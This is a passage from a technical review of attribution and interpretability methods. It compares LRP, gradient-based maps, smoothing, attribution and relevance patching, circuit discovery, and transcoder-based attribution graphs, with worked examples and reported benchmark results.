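Dombrowski and colleagues also explain why such small changes are enough. If a network takes two numbers as input, the inputs that give the same output form a contour line like those on a hiking map. With more numbers, they form a surface. The gradient always points at a right angle to this surface. A change that keeps the output the same moves the input along the surface, so the gradient's direction changes only as fast as the surface bends.

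Circular contours show how curvature affects the gradient's direction. Suppose the output is the distance from the origin, so each contour is a circle and the gradient points straight outward. Moving 0.1 along a circle of radius 1 turns the gradient by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), while moving the same distance along a circle of radius 0.05 turns it by 2 radians (about 115 degrees).

The general result applies to networks that use softplus, a rounded version of ReLU:

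softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

A large β makes the bend at zero sharp, as in a ReLU, and a small β makes it gentle. Let n(x) be the gradient scaled to length 1. For two inputs p and q on the same surface, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ β · C · d(p, q)

Here λ is the largest curvature of the surface in the area, d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path between the inputs along the surface, and C is a constant that depends on the weights. The theorem holds only if the gradient stays far enough from zero in that area.

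In the formula, fragility has two sources. The first is curvature, which has no upper limit in a ReLU network because the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges. In the network that returns the larger of two numbers, for example, the near-ties (2.01, 2) and (2, 2.01) lie on the same contour, on either side of a right-angled corner. The second is the distance between two points along the surface, which can be much longer than the straight line between them if the surface is strongly folded. Two nearly identical images can therefore be far apart by the distance used in the bound.

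The bound is probably a weak guarantee for deep networks, because its proof multiplies the sizes of the weight matrices together, and the product can become very large. The bound's dependence on β is more useful, because the analyst can change β.

The theorem covers only the gradient. An LRP map is generally not perpendicular to the surface, so curvature does not limit its changes as directly. Dombrowski and colleagues expected a similar result for propagation because their experiments gave similar outcomes, but they left the proof to future work.

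### Smoothing the activation functions

Because of this dependence on β, Dombrowski and colleagues propose a remedy they call β-smoothing. The original network still makes the prediction, but the analyst computes the map in a copy that replaces ReLU with softplus. The slope of softplus rises from 0.27 to 0.73 as z goes from −1/β to 1/β, a range of 0.02 when β = 100 and 2 when β = 1. Values of β around 1 worked well in practice.

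Lowering β restored the original map for an altered photograph, both for LRP and for the gradient. Attempts to manipulate the smoothed maps directly were also much less successful. SmoothGrad gave comparable protection, but it typically needs 10 to 50 noisy copies of the image, while β-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent for a network with a single layer if the noise in SmoothGrad follows a particular bell-shaped distribution. For deeper networks, they found only that the maps look similar.

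These results weaken the case that propagation makes attributions more stable. Smoothing made both families more robust, so LRP alone does not provide all the robustness that smoothing adds. Dombrowski and colleagues also observed that gradient maps looked more like LRP maps as β fell. LRP maps may therefore look clean partly because of a kind of smoothing that gradient methods can also use.

A drawback of smoothing is that the copy does not compute the same function as the original. Dombrowski and colleagues had to start from a higher β on DenseNet-121, a deep network with many skip connections, because the maps from a smoother copy did not resemble those from the original. Rieger and Hansen object that using one network to classify and another to explain defeats the purpose of the explanation. A similar objection applies to SmoothGrad, which explains a blurred version of the network, and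 to LRP with frozen factors, which explains a simplified one.

### Averaging over many networks

Another approach averages over networks instead of inputs. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of them, and it makes a prediction by drawing several sets and averaging the outputs. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, 2021) averages LRP maps in the same way.

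The tests measured stability as the share of the most relevant pixels that remain among the most relevant after a small change to the image. For the top 20% of pixels, a score of 1 means that all of them stay in the top 20%, while two unrelated maps would score about 0.2 by chance. Some of the changes were aimed at the prediction and others at the map itself.

LRP scored poorly on stability in ordinary networks, even when the prediction hardly changed. It was considerably more stable in Bayesian networks, in tests on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. The improvement appeared with the ε-rule, the γ-rule and the positive-only rule. Networks trained on altered images, a common way to protect predictions, had less stable LRP maps than Bayesian networks did. On small colour photographs, a Bayesian ResNet improved stability only modestly.

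Carbone and colleagues explain the effect through the directions in which an image can change. Some directions lead to other realistic images, and the training data determine how the network responds to them. Most directions lead to images unlike any in the data. Training does not fix the gradient in those directions, so it can differ greatly between two networks that give the same outputs on all realistic images. They prove that this arbitrary part of the gradient averages to zero over a Bayesian network, in the limit of unlimited data and width. They suspect that the colour photographs were too complex, and too few, for this limit to be a good approximation.

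The theorem is about gradients and, according to the paper, holds for any gradient-based attribution. The paper extends it to LRP by writing the LRP map as a Taylor expansion of the whole network around a root point, so Sixt and Landgraf's objections to deep Taylor decomposition apply to that step. The experiments compared types of network and used LRP throughout. They are good evidence that averaging over networks makes LRP steadier, but they do not show that LRP is steadier than a gradient map averaged in the same way. The largest averages used 100 sampled networks, so LRP also loses the advantage of needing only a single fast pass.

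### Removing pixels in order of relevance

Much of the evidence that authors offer for LRP comes from a different kind of test, called pixel-flipping. The tester removes the pixels with the highest scores first and records how quickly the output falls. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test from single pixels to small regions of colour photographs. Their score is the average drop in the output over L steps:

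AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σₖ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), for k from 0 to L

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after the tester removes k regions, and the final score is the average over all images. Suppose the output starts at 10 and falls to 6, 5 and 4 as the tester removes three regions. The drops from the starting output are 0, 4, 5 and 6, which average 3.75. If the tester removes the same regions in another order and the output falls to 9, 8 and 4, the average is 2.25. A higher score means the map ranked the important regions first.

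Samek and colleagues used two image classifiers and 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. They replaced 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels, or 15.7% of each image, with random values and repeated this ten times. LRP had the highest scores on all three collections, and its ε-rule did slightly better than its αβ-rule. Deconvolution, an older method that sends a signal back through the network's filters, came second.

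Maps based on the size of the gradient came last, and on one collection of photographs they did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues suggest that those photographs differed from the classifier's training data, so the gradient was computed in a region where the classifier had never learned anything reliable. They also acknowledge that the size of the gradient measures something slightly different from LRP. The test did not include gradient × input, or SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which did not appear until 2017.

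The same work found that LRP maps were less noisy. As compressed image files, they averaged 13 to 14 kilobytes, compared with 22 to 25 for gradient maps. A smaller file means less clutter within a single map, but a clean map can still change completely when the image changes slightly.

Pixel-flipping measures faithfulness, and a method can do well on it without being stable. For two nearly equal inputs to the maximum network, gradient × input and the positive-only rule rank the inputs in the same order, so they get identical removal scores even though one method is about a hundred times more stable. Scores also depend on how the tester removes pixels, so Montavon and colleagues advise keeping the altered image as realistic as possible.

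### Removal tests from 2026

More recent removal tests use data other than photographs, and transformers rather than convolutional networks. In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) studied LaBraM, a transformer that reads EEG, the electrical activity of the brain recorded by electrodes on the scalp. They trained it further to tell whether a person was moving, or imagining moving, the left or the right fist. They then replaced the signals of ten electrodes with an average value, starting with the most relevant electrode.

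Over 596 recordings, the average drop was 0.804 for LRP, 0.340 for gradient × input and 0.052 for a random order. The drops varied widely between recordings, but the sample is large enough that the uncertainty in each average is about 0.04 or less. The drop was therefore clearly largest for LRP on this network. However, the network was the best of five training runs, and gradient × input was the only gradient method tested.

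In a task where the network had to detect heartbeats in the EEG, the LRP maps from the five training runs, each averaged over the test recordings, differed only in sign. They placed all the relevance at the electrode closest to the heart, as expected, but it was positive in some runs and negative in others. An analyst could therefore rely on the location of the relevance after retraining, but not on its sign. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with a gradient method.

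Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, also included Integrated Gradients. Their three models identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. Two are language models that read a cell as a list of gene names, ordered from most to least active. The third, scGPT, reads gene names with their activity levels. The score combines removal in both orders, as in the AttnLRP tests, and higher is better.

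| Model | LRP, frozen attention | AttnLRP | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, Pythia-410M | 1.198 | 1.283 | −0.600 | 1.160 | 0.013 |
| Language model, Gemma2-2B | 1.085 | 0.945 | −0.121 | 0.068 | 0.005 |
| scGPT, blood cells | 4.948 | 5.140 | 0.268 | −1.576 | −0.008 |

On the smaller language model, Integrated Gradients came within 10% of both versions of LRP, while gradient × input did worse than a random order. If gradient × input had been the only gradient method tested, propagation would have seemed much better than gradient methods in general. Integrated Gradients failed on the other two models, perhaps partly because of the choice of baseline. LRP, which needs no baseline from the analyst, was the only approach that worked on all three models. The comparison did not include SmoothGrad.

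### Checking scores against known answers

Faithful scores reflect what a network has learned, which may differ from how the world works. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues examined this difference using simulated cells, for which they knew exactly which genes regulate which others. They trained a model to predict what happens to a cell when one gene is disturbed. LRP scores for the disturbance matched the true regulation about as well as the model's predictions did, but much less well than the simulated data did. LRP could not recover relationships that the model had only partly learned.

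Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, compared attribution scores with known physical equations. They trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a simple, chaotic model of convection with three variables. They calculated reference scores for each family of methods from the equations, without using the network. They place LRP in the same family as gradient × input because both weight a derivative by the input and neither requires the analyst to choose a baseline. Integrated Gradients has its own reference scores, which include the chosen baseline.

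Higgs and colleagues conclude that the families of methods address different questions and do not approximate a single true explanation. The network's forecasts were almost perfect (R² of 0.9999), yet its attribution scores could differ most from the physical references where it forecast best.

The Lorenz system also shows why the most stable attribution map is not always the best one. In most places, a small change in the starting point has little effect on the forecast, but near the centre, a small change in two of the three variables can send the system along a very different path. Accurate attribution scores therefore have to change quickly near the centre, and a method that kept them steady would hide how sensitive the forecast is there.

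## Tests in language models: comparison with direct interventions

Removal tests on images and brain recordings check the scores of inputs. In language models, researchers often want to score parts inside the network, such as a layer or an attention head, and they can check these scores directly with activation patching.

### Three formulas and one changed factor

Activation patching compares an original prompt x with a patch prompt x′ that differs from it in a controlled way. A single number L summarises the output. It is often the difference between two logits, the raw scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. If n(x) is the activation of component n on the original prompt, the effect of n is

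c(n) = L(x, with n(x′) in place of n(x)) − L(x)

Attribution patching (AtP), which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda introduced, avoids a separate forward pass for every component by estimating all the effects at once from the gradient at the original prompt:

AtP(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n

Relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues developed with Nanda, replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

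RelP(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ρ(n)

An activation is a list of numbers, so the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. For each entry, ρ is the relevance divided by the activation. AtP and RelP use the same change in activation but multiply it by different quantities, which is the only difference between them. Both take two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components. Researchers then average the scores over many pairs of prompts.

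To compute ρ, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used LRP-0 for linear layers, which leaves the ordinary derivative unchanged. They froze the normalisation denominators and the multipliers in the activation functions, and applied the half rule in models with gates. They used no special rule for attention. RelP in this form is therefore the gradient with a few frozen factors. It uses neither the γ-rule nor the positive-only rule, so the argument that those rules improve stability by limiting cancellation and removing jumps doesn't apply to it.

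### Where the gradient estimate fails

AtP assumes that the output changes linearly as the activation moves from n(x) to n(x′). This works for small changes but often fails in the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. Patching the residual stream at some position replaces everything that earlier layers have added there, whereas patching one attention head replaces only one term of the sum. The next layer then normalises the result, which is a nonlinear operation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that Nanda considers these large activations and the normalisation the main causes of the failure.

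AtP also does poorly on the first MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer of GPT-2 Small, which is the feed-forward part of the first transformer layer. According to Nanda, this MLP layer works as an extension of the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each token. Patching it is therefore close to swapping the token, which is a large change.

The earlier normalisation example, y = x₁/‖x‖, shows how freezing the denominator changes the coefficients. At (3, 4) the output is 0.6 and the gradient is (0.128, −0.096). With the denominator frozen, the coefficients are (0.2, 0). The table compares the effects estimated from each with the true effect of patching in other values.

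| Patched values | True effect | AtP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.1, 4) | 0.0126 | 0.0128 | 0.02 |
| (4, 3) | 0.2 | 0.224 | 0.2 |
| (5, 0) | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.4 |
| (−3, −4) | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| (6, 8) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

RelP is exact in the three middle rows, where the patch changes the direction of the activation but not its length. AtP estimates no effect for the reversal to (−3, −4), because the gradient along the line through the origin is zero. In the last row, the patch only doubles the length, which normalisation cancels, so the true effect is zero, but RelP's estimate is not.

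For the tiny patch in the first row, AtP is almost exact and RelP is about 60% too high. The coefficient ρ is therefore a better estimate for a particular kind of large change, not a more accurate derivative. Two prompts that contain the same words in different roles probably produce activations of similar length, which may be why RelP suits the standard tests.

### Correlation with patching on indirect objects

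Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both estimates on indirect object identification, a standard task in this field. A typical prompt is "After Anna and Paul went to the park, Anna gave a ball to", and the model should continue with "Paul". The patch prompt swaps the roles of the two names, so the correct answer becomes "Anna".

They built 100 such pairs from three sentence templates and used eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. L was the difference between the logits of the two names. For each model, they computed the Pearson correlation (1 is a perfect linear match) between the estimated effects and those from activation patching.

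| Model | MLP outputs, AtP | MLP outputs, RelP | Attention outputs, AtP | Attention outputs, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
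| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

Across the eight models, the median correlation rises from 0.50 to 0.96 for MLP outputs and from 0.69 to 0.88 in the residual stream. The most extreme result is for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rises from 0.006 to 0.956.

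For attention outputs, AtP already scored above 0.87 in six of the eight models, which left little room for improvement. In GPT-2 Small, AtP did slightly better than RelP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that studying the gradients in self-attention more closely and choosing better rules could improve these results.

Both methods are weak on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test. RelP's best correlation is 0.622, so it accounts for only about 39% of the variation in the patching effects. One model is not enough to show that RelP gets worse with size, but how well it works on models much larger than GPT-2 remains uncertain.

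Correlation also ignores scale, so an estimate that is ten times too large everywhere still gets a perfect score. These results concern faithfulness, not stability. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues present RelP as an answer to the noise and unreliability of gradients in large networks, but they used one task with three templates and did not measure how much rewording the prompts changes the scores.

### Finding circuits and single neurons

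A circuit is a small part of the computation graph that is responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers often find one by scoring every component and keeping those with the highest scores. They then test it by replacing the activations of everything outside the circuit with average values. The faithfulness of a circuit C is the share of the model's performance that remains:

F(C) = (L(C) − L(∅)) / (L(M) − L(∅))

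Here L(M) is the result for the full model, and L(∅) is the result when every component has its average value. If these are 4 and 0, a circuit with a result of 3 has a faithfulness of 0.75. Completeness is the same ratio for the components outside the circuit, so a good circuit has a faithfulness near 1 and a completeness near 0.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia-70M that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They scored the model's neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few units that are easier to interpret. They used 300 examples to find the circuits and 100 others to test them.

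Circuits from RelP were about as faithful as circuits from Integrated Gradients (IG) with 10 steps, and somewhat more faithful when they consisted of neurons. RelP's main advantage over this stronger gradient method is that it takes less computation, with one backward pass instead of 10. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it.

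RelP did better on a larger model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) applied it to single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, again on subject-verb agreement. This version also froze the attention weights, unlike the original. RelP beat 10-step IG in almost all settings, and about 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. For sparse autoencoder features in the residual stream, RelP brought no improvement.

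Another test of the scores was to rescale the activation of one neuron that RelP had scored highly, on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most of the 50 questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

RelP's advantage disappeared on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores larger components and the edges between them. Scores here are the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better. On Llama 3.1, the best version of RelP averaged 0.08 over five tasks. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies AtP to edges, also averaged 0.08, and a version with Integrated Gradients averaged 0.10. Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method on the benchmark, but it was the sole winner on only one of the five. An edge carries one component's contribution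 to another component's input, usually a small part of the residual stream, so the straight-line estimate may be good enough there.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses RelP more cautiously, treating its scores as hypotheses and checking the highest-ranked neurons by intervention. The paper studies how number agreement develops as Pythia models train. Pythia-1B reached 99% accuracy on the task after 2% of its training. Its accuracy changed little after that, but the circuit behind it kept changing. Two attention heads carried the information about the grammatical subject early in training, and a different head carried it later. By the end, 18 neurons and a single head made up the main channel for agreement.

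An attribution that stayed the same throughout this training would have been wrong. The interventions allow Yao and colleagues to treat the shift as a change in the model rather than noise in the scores.

### Adding a second-order term to the gradient

The failures of AtP can also be repaired without LRP. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the gradient and add the next term of the Taylor expansion. If a is the original activation and δ is the change that patching makes to it, then

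L(a + δ) − L(a) = ∇L · δ + ½ · δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is AtP. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. H is too large to compute in full, but the formula contains only the product Hδ, which a second backward pass can compute. The correction takes a little under three times as long as AtP.

In the normalisation example, AtP estimates the effect of patching in (4, 3) as 0.224. The second-order term lowers this to 0.209, closer to the true value of 0.2. For the larger patch (5, 0), the correction raises the estimate from 0.64 to 0.704, further from the true value of 0.4. Dividing the path into K steps and applying the correction at each one reduces this error. With two steps, the estimate is 0.448. Zhang and Wang prove that the upper bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K², provided that the second derivatives don't change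 too abruptly along the path.

The error is the average over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table shows some of the results. One task is completing factual statements.

| Model and task | AtP | One-step correction | Five-step correction | IG, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
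| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

The five-step correction matches IG when both use the same number of backward passes per component. Zhang and Wang did not run IG for each head separately on the two largest models because they estimated it would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. The one-step correction overshoots badly on Pythia-410M, as it does for the large patch in the example. All the methods have large errors on factual statements.

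Much as in the RelP tests, the gradient estimate was good for attention and poor in the residual stream. In Pythia-410M, the median relative error of AtP was 4.1% for attention heads and 45.4% for the residual stream. The one-step correction reduced these to 1.1% and 13.6%. In both sets of tests, which separate groups ran, a suitable correction helped most where the gradient estimate was poor.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the network responds after the patched component. The curvature responsible for this error was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They conclude that corrections limited to local curvature cannot work well. This objection does not clearly apply to RelP, which changes the derivatives at operations all the way from the patched component to the output.

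Still, changing the backward pass does not always help. Zhang and Wang tested GIM, which alters the gradient of the softmax in attention. It was significantly worse than AtP on 12 of 13 tasks, although it reduced the error in a smaller test on the attention heads of Pythia-410M. GIM was designed to score edges, so these tests did not use it as intended.

AtP can match patching closely overall and still badly underestimate the effect of an important attention head. In tests by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, the two methods had a correlation of 0.979 for attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. One head in that model detects repeated names and has the seventh-largest effect on the indirect-object task. Its true effect is 0.765, but AtP estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The second-order correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

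Zhang and Wang also use the size of the correction as a warning. Their reliability score divides it by the AtP estimate:

½ · |δᵀHδ| / |∇L · δ|

For this head the score is 1.32, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were off by that much. RelP does not come with a score that flags unreliable estimates.

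Zhang and Wang left RelP out of their comparison because it works at a different level of detail, so it is still unknown which repair is more accurate. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with 10 for the five-step correction. The correction approaches the true effect as the number of steps grows, whereas the error from a frozen factor remains even for very small patches. The correction's success also means that poor AtP results are evidence only against the gradient at a single point, not against gradients in general.

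### Consistency across prompts and tasks

Even a perfect estimate of activation patching could be unstable, because the patching effects themselves depend on the prompts. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that circuits found with a fixed template do not always carry over to paraphrases, and that different patch prompts for the same task can lead to different circuits.

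Zhang and colleagues' alternative averages the gradient over paraphrases of each prompt, then looks for directions that many prompts share. It resembles SmoothGrad, but it rewords the prompt instead of adding random noise and uses gradients with respect to the model's weights. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, it performed about as well as or better than EAP and its variants, and it needed no patch prompts. They did not compare it with RelP.

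Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared RelP and a gradient method directly on whether circuits recur from one input to the next. Their gradient method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m points between the two prompts:

EAP-IG(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂L/∂n at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′), for k from 0 to m − 1

Here z and z′ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, and m was 5. Their version of RelP froze the attention weights, as Arora and colleagues' version did.

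The experiments covered five models and six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and science questions, with 1,000 examples of each task. Each example's circuit was the top 10% of components for that example, and the task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If an example's circuit has 20 components and 16 of them are in the task's circuit, the share for that example is 80%.

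They also measured specificity by setting a circuit's activations to zero. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy on a task when they zeroed its own circuit, minus the average drop when they zeroed the other tasks' circuits.

| Measure | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Median reuse, single neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, attention heads and MLP layers | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
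| Specificity gap, single neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

For heads and layers, the gradient method reused more of the same components than RelP did, and for single neurons the two were nearly equal, so RelP was not more consistent overall.

EAP-IG's higher reuse is not clearly an advantage. Its circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily, and removing one task's circuit did about as much damage as removing another's. In two Gemma 2 models, more than 90% of the components in its circuits were MLP layers. A method that selects the same general-purpose layers for every prompt will score well on reuse, just as a constant heatmap scores well on stability. RelP's circuits varied more between examples but were slightly more specific to their task.

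Low reuse of neurons isn't necessarily a fault, because two addition problems with different numbers may depend on different neurons. Reuse compares separate examples of a task, so it doesn't measure stability under small changes. Measuring that would require rewording a single prompt while keeping its meaning, which Li and Subramani did not do.

The two methods also disagreed about which components matter. The rank correlation between their scores for heads and layers on the same example averaged 0.36. For the same task, 23% of the components that appeared in either method's circuit appeared in both. By the same measure, the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

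## Attribution graphs over learned features

A circuit made of attention heads, MLP layers or neurons shows which parts matter but not what they represent. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers at Anthropic therefore trace contributions between learned features. Their method produces an attribution graph for a single prompt, in which the nodes are features and the edges show the direct effect of one feature on another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it mainly on an 18-layer research model. A companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues applies it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

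### Replacing the MLP layers

A transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. It has many more units than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. The units are the features, and many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as the word "digital" or the topic of basketball. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to find circuits one layer at a time.

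Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ D(k→ℓ) · a(k), for k from 1 to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) the feature activations, and ŷ(ℓ) the approximate MLP output. E and D are learned matrices. JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces the squared error of ŷ and penalises feature activity.

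The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token and a normalised error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and a normalised error of 21.7%.

Letting features write to several layers makes the graphs simpler. On a prompt for the country that goes with Copenhagen, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders at each layer.

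### Why the edges are exact on one prompt

Replacing the MLP layers with the features gives a replacement model, but its errors build up from layer to layer. For a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They freeze the attention weights and normalisation denominators at the values the original model computed, and add error nodes that supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes one such node for each token position and layer. The local model's activations and outputs then match the original model's exactly.

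The only nonlinearity left is the threshold of each feature. Everything between one feature's activation and the next feature's input is linear, so the edge from source s to target t is

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

The weight w of the edge from s to t is the sum of the effects along every path from s to t that goes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads without passing through another feature. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold is applied.

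Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1 has two source features, with activations 2 and 1 and weights 1.5 and −0.5, and an error node that contributes 0.3. The edges are 3, −0.5 and 0.3, and they sum to the feature's input, 2.8, which is above the threshold. Each weight is also the derivative of this input with respect to the source feature's activation, so each edge is a gradient × input score with frozen factors. LRP-0 would give the same numbers, as it does for any weighted sum. For a single edge, propagation therefore has no advantage over the gradient, and the robustness of the graph depends on the features and on what the analyst freezes.

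The sum is exact only on the prompt from which the frozen values were taken. If an attention head carries 75% of a source's signal to the target on one prompt and 25% on another, that part of the edge shrinks by two thirds. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's reconstruction on each input, so these terms must also be recomputed for each prompt.

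Even on the same prompt, the edges may not predict the effect of an intervention. If the first source in the example falls from 2 to 0.5, the target's input falls to 0.55, below the threshold, and the target switches off. In the original model, the change could also alter the attention weights and the denominators.

### Influence along every path

An edge represents only a direct effect, but a token may influence the output through a long chain of features. To measure this indirect influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide each node's incoming weights by their sum. Each row of the resulting matrix A gives the fractions of a node's total incoming weight that come from the other nodes.

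In the following toy graph, the output draws on two features, F1 and F2, and they draw on two tokens.

| Target | F1 | F2 | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| F1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| F2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Token 1 reaches the output only through F1, so its influence is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. Token 2 reaches it through both features, so its influence is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.55.

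The matrix A² contains these two-step totals, A³ would contain the three-step totals, and so on. The influence over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends because the graph has no loops. In the toy graph, no path has three steps, so A³ = 0. Multiplying (I − A) by (I + A + A²) gives I − A³ = I, which confirms that I + A + A² is the inverse of I − A. A computer can therefore find all the influences with one matrix inversion, without listing the paths.

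Ameisen and colleagues use these influences to prune the graph. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, the default left 55 nodes, while a 95% threshold left 236.

### What absolute values lose

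Dividing influence into shares that add up to 1 is a form of relevance propagation. Like the absolute-size rule that Bach and colleagues constructed for linear classifiers, it avoids dividing by a small net sum but loses whether each effect is positive or negative.

In the earlier example, the edges of 3, −0.5 and 0.3 become shares of 79%, 13% and 8%. The second source inhibits the feature, but its share is positive, like the first source's. Opposing paths also no longer cancel. If a token raises the output by 3 through one feature and lowers it by 3 through another, its net contribution is zero, but with absolute values each path has a share of one half, so the token has an influence of 1.

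Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which matches the positive-only rule and removes inhibition from the calculation. An analyst can still recover the direction of a direct effect from the original signed edges, but only for edges that survive pruning.

### How well the graphs match the model

The full replacement model, without frozen values or error nodes, is the hardest test of the transcoder. In the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still reports about 50%.

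The local replacement model's output matches the original model's by construction, so the match is no evidence of quality. Ameisen and colleagues instead measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the tokens. If F1 in the toy graph got 0.6 of its input from token 1, 0.2 from token 2 and 0.2 from an error node, the tokens' influences would be 0.45 and 0.40, and the replacement score would be their sum, 0.85. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives partial credit for important nodes' non-error inputs.

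For one representative prompt, the cross-layer transcoder's graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. The graph from per-layer transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78. Both graphs therefore accounted for most inputs to the important nodes, but errors interrupted many more of the long paths in the per-layer graph.

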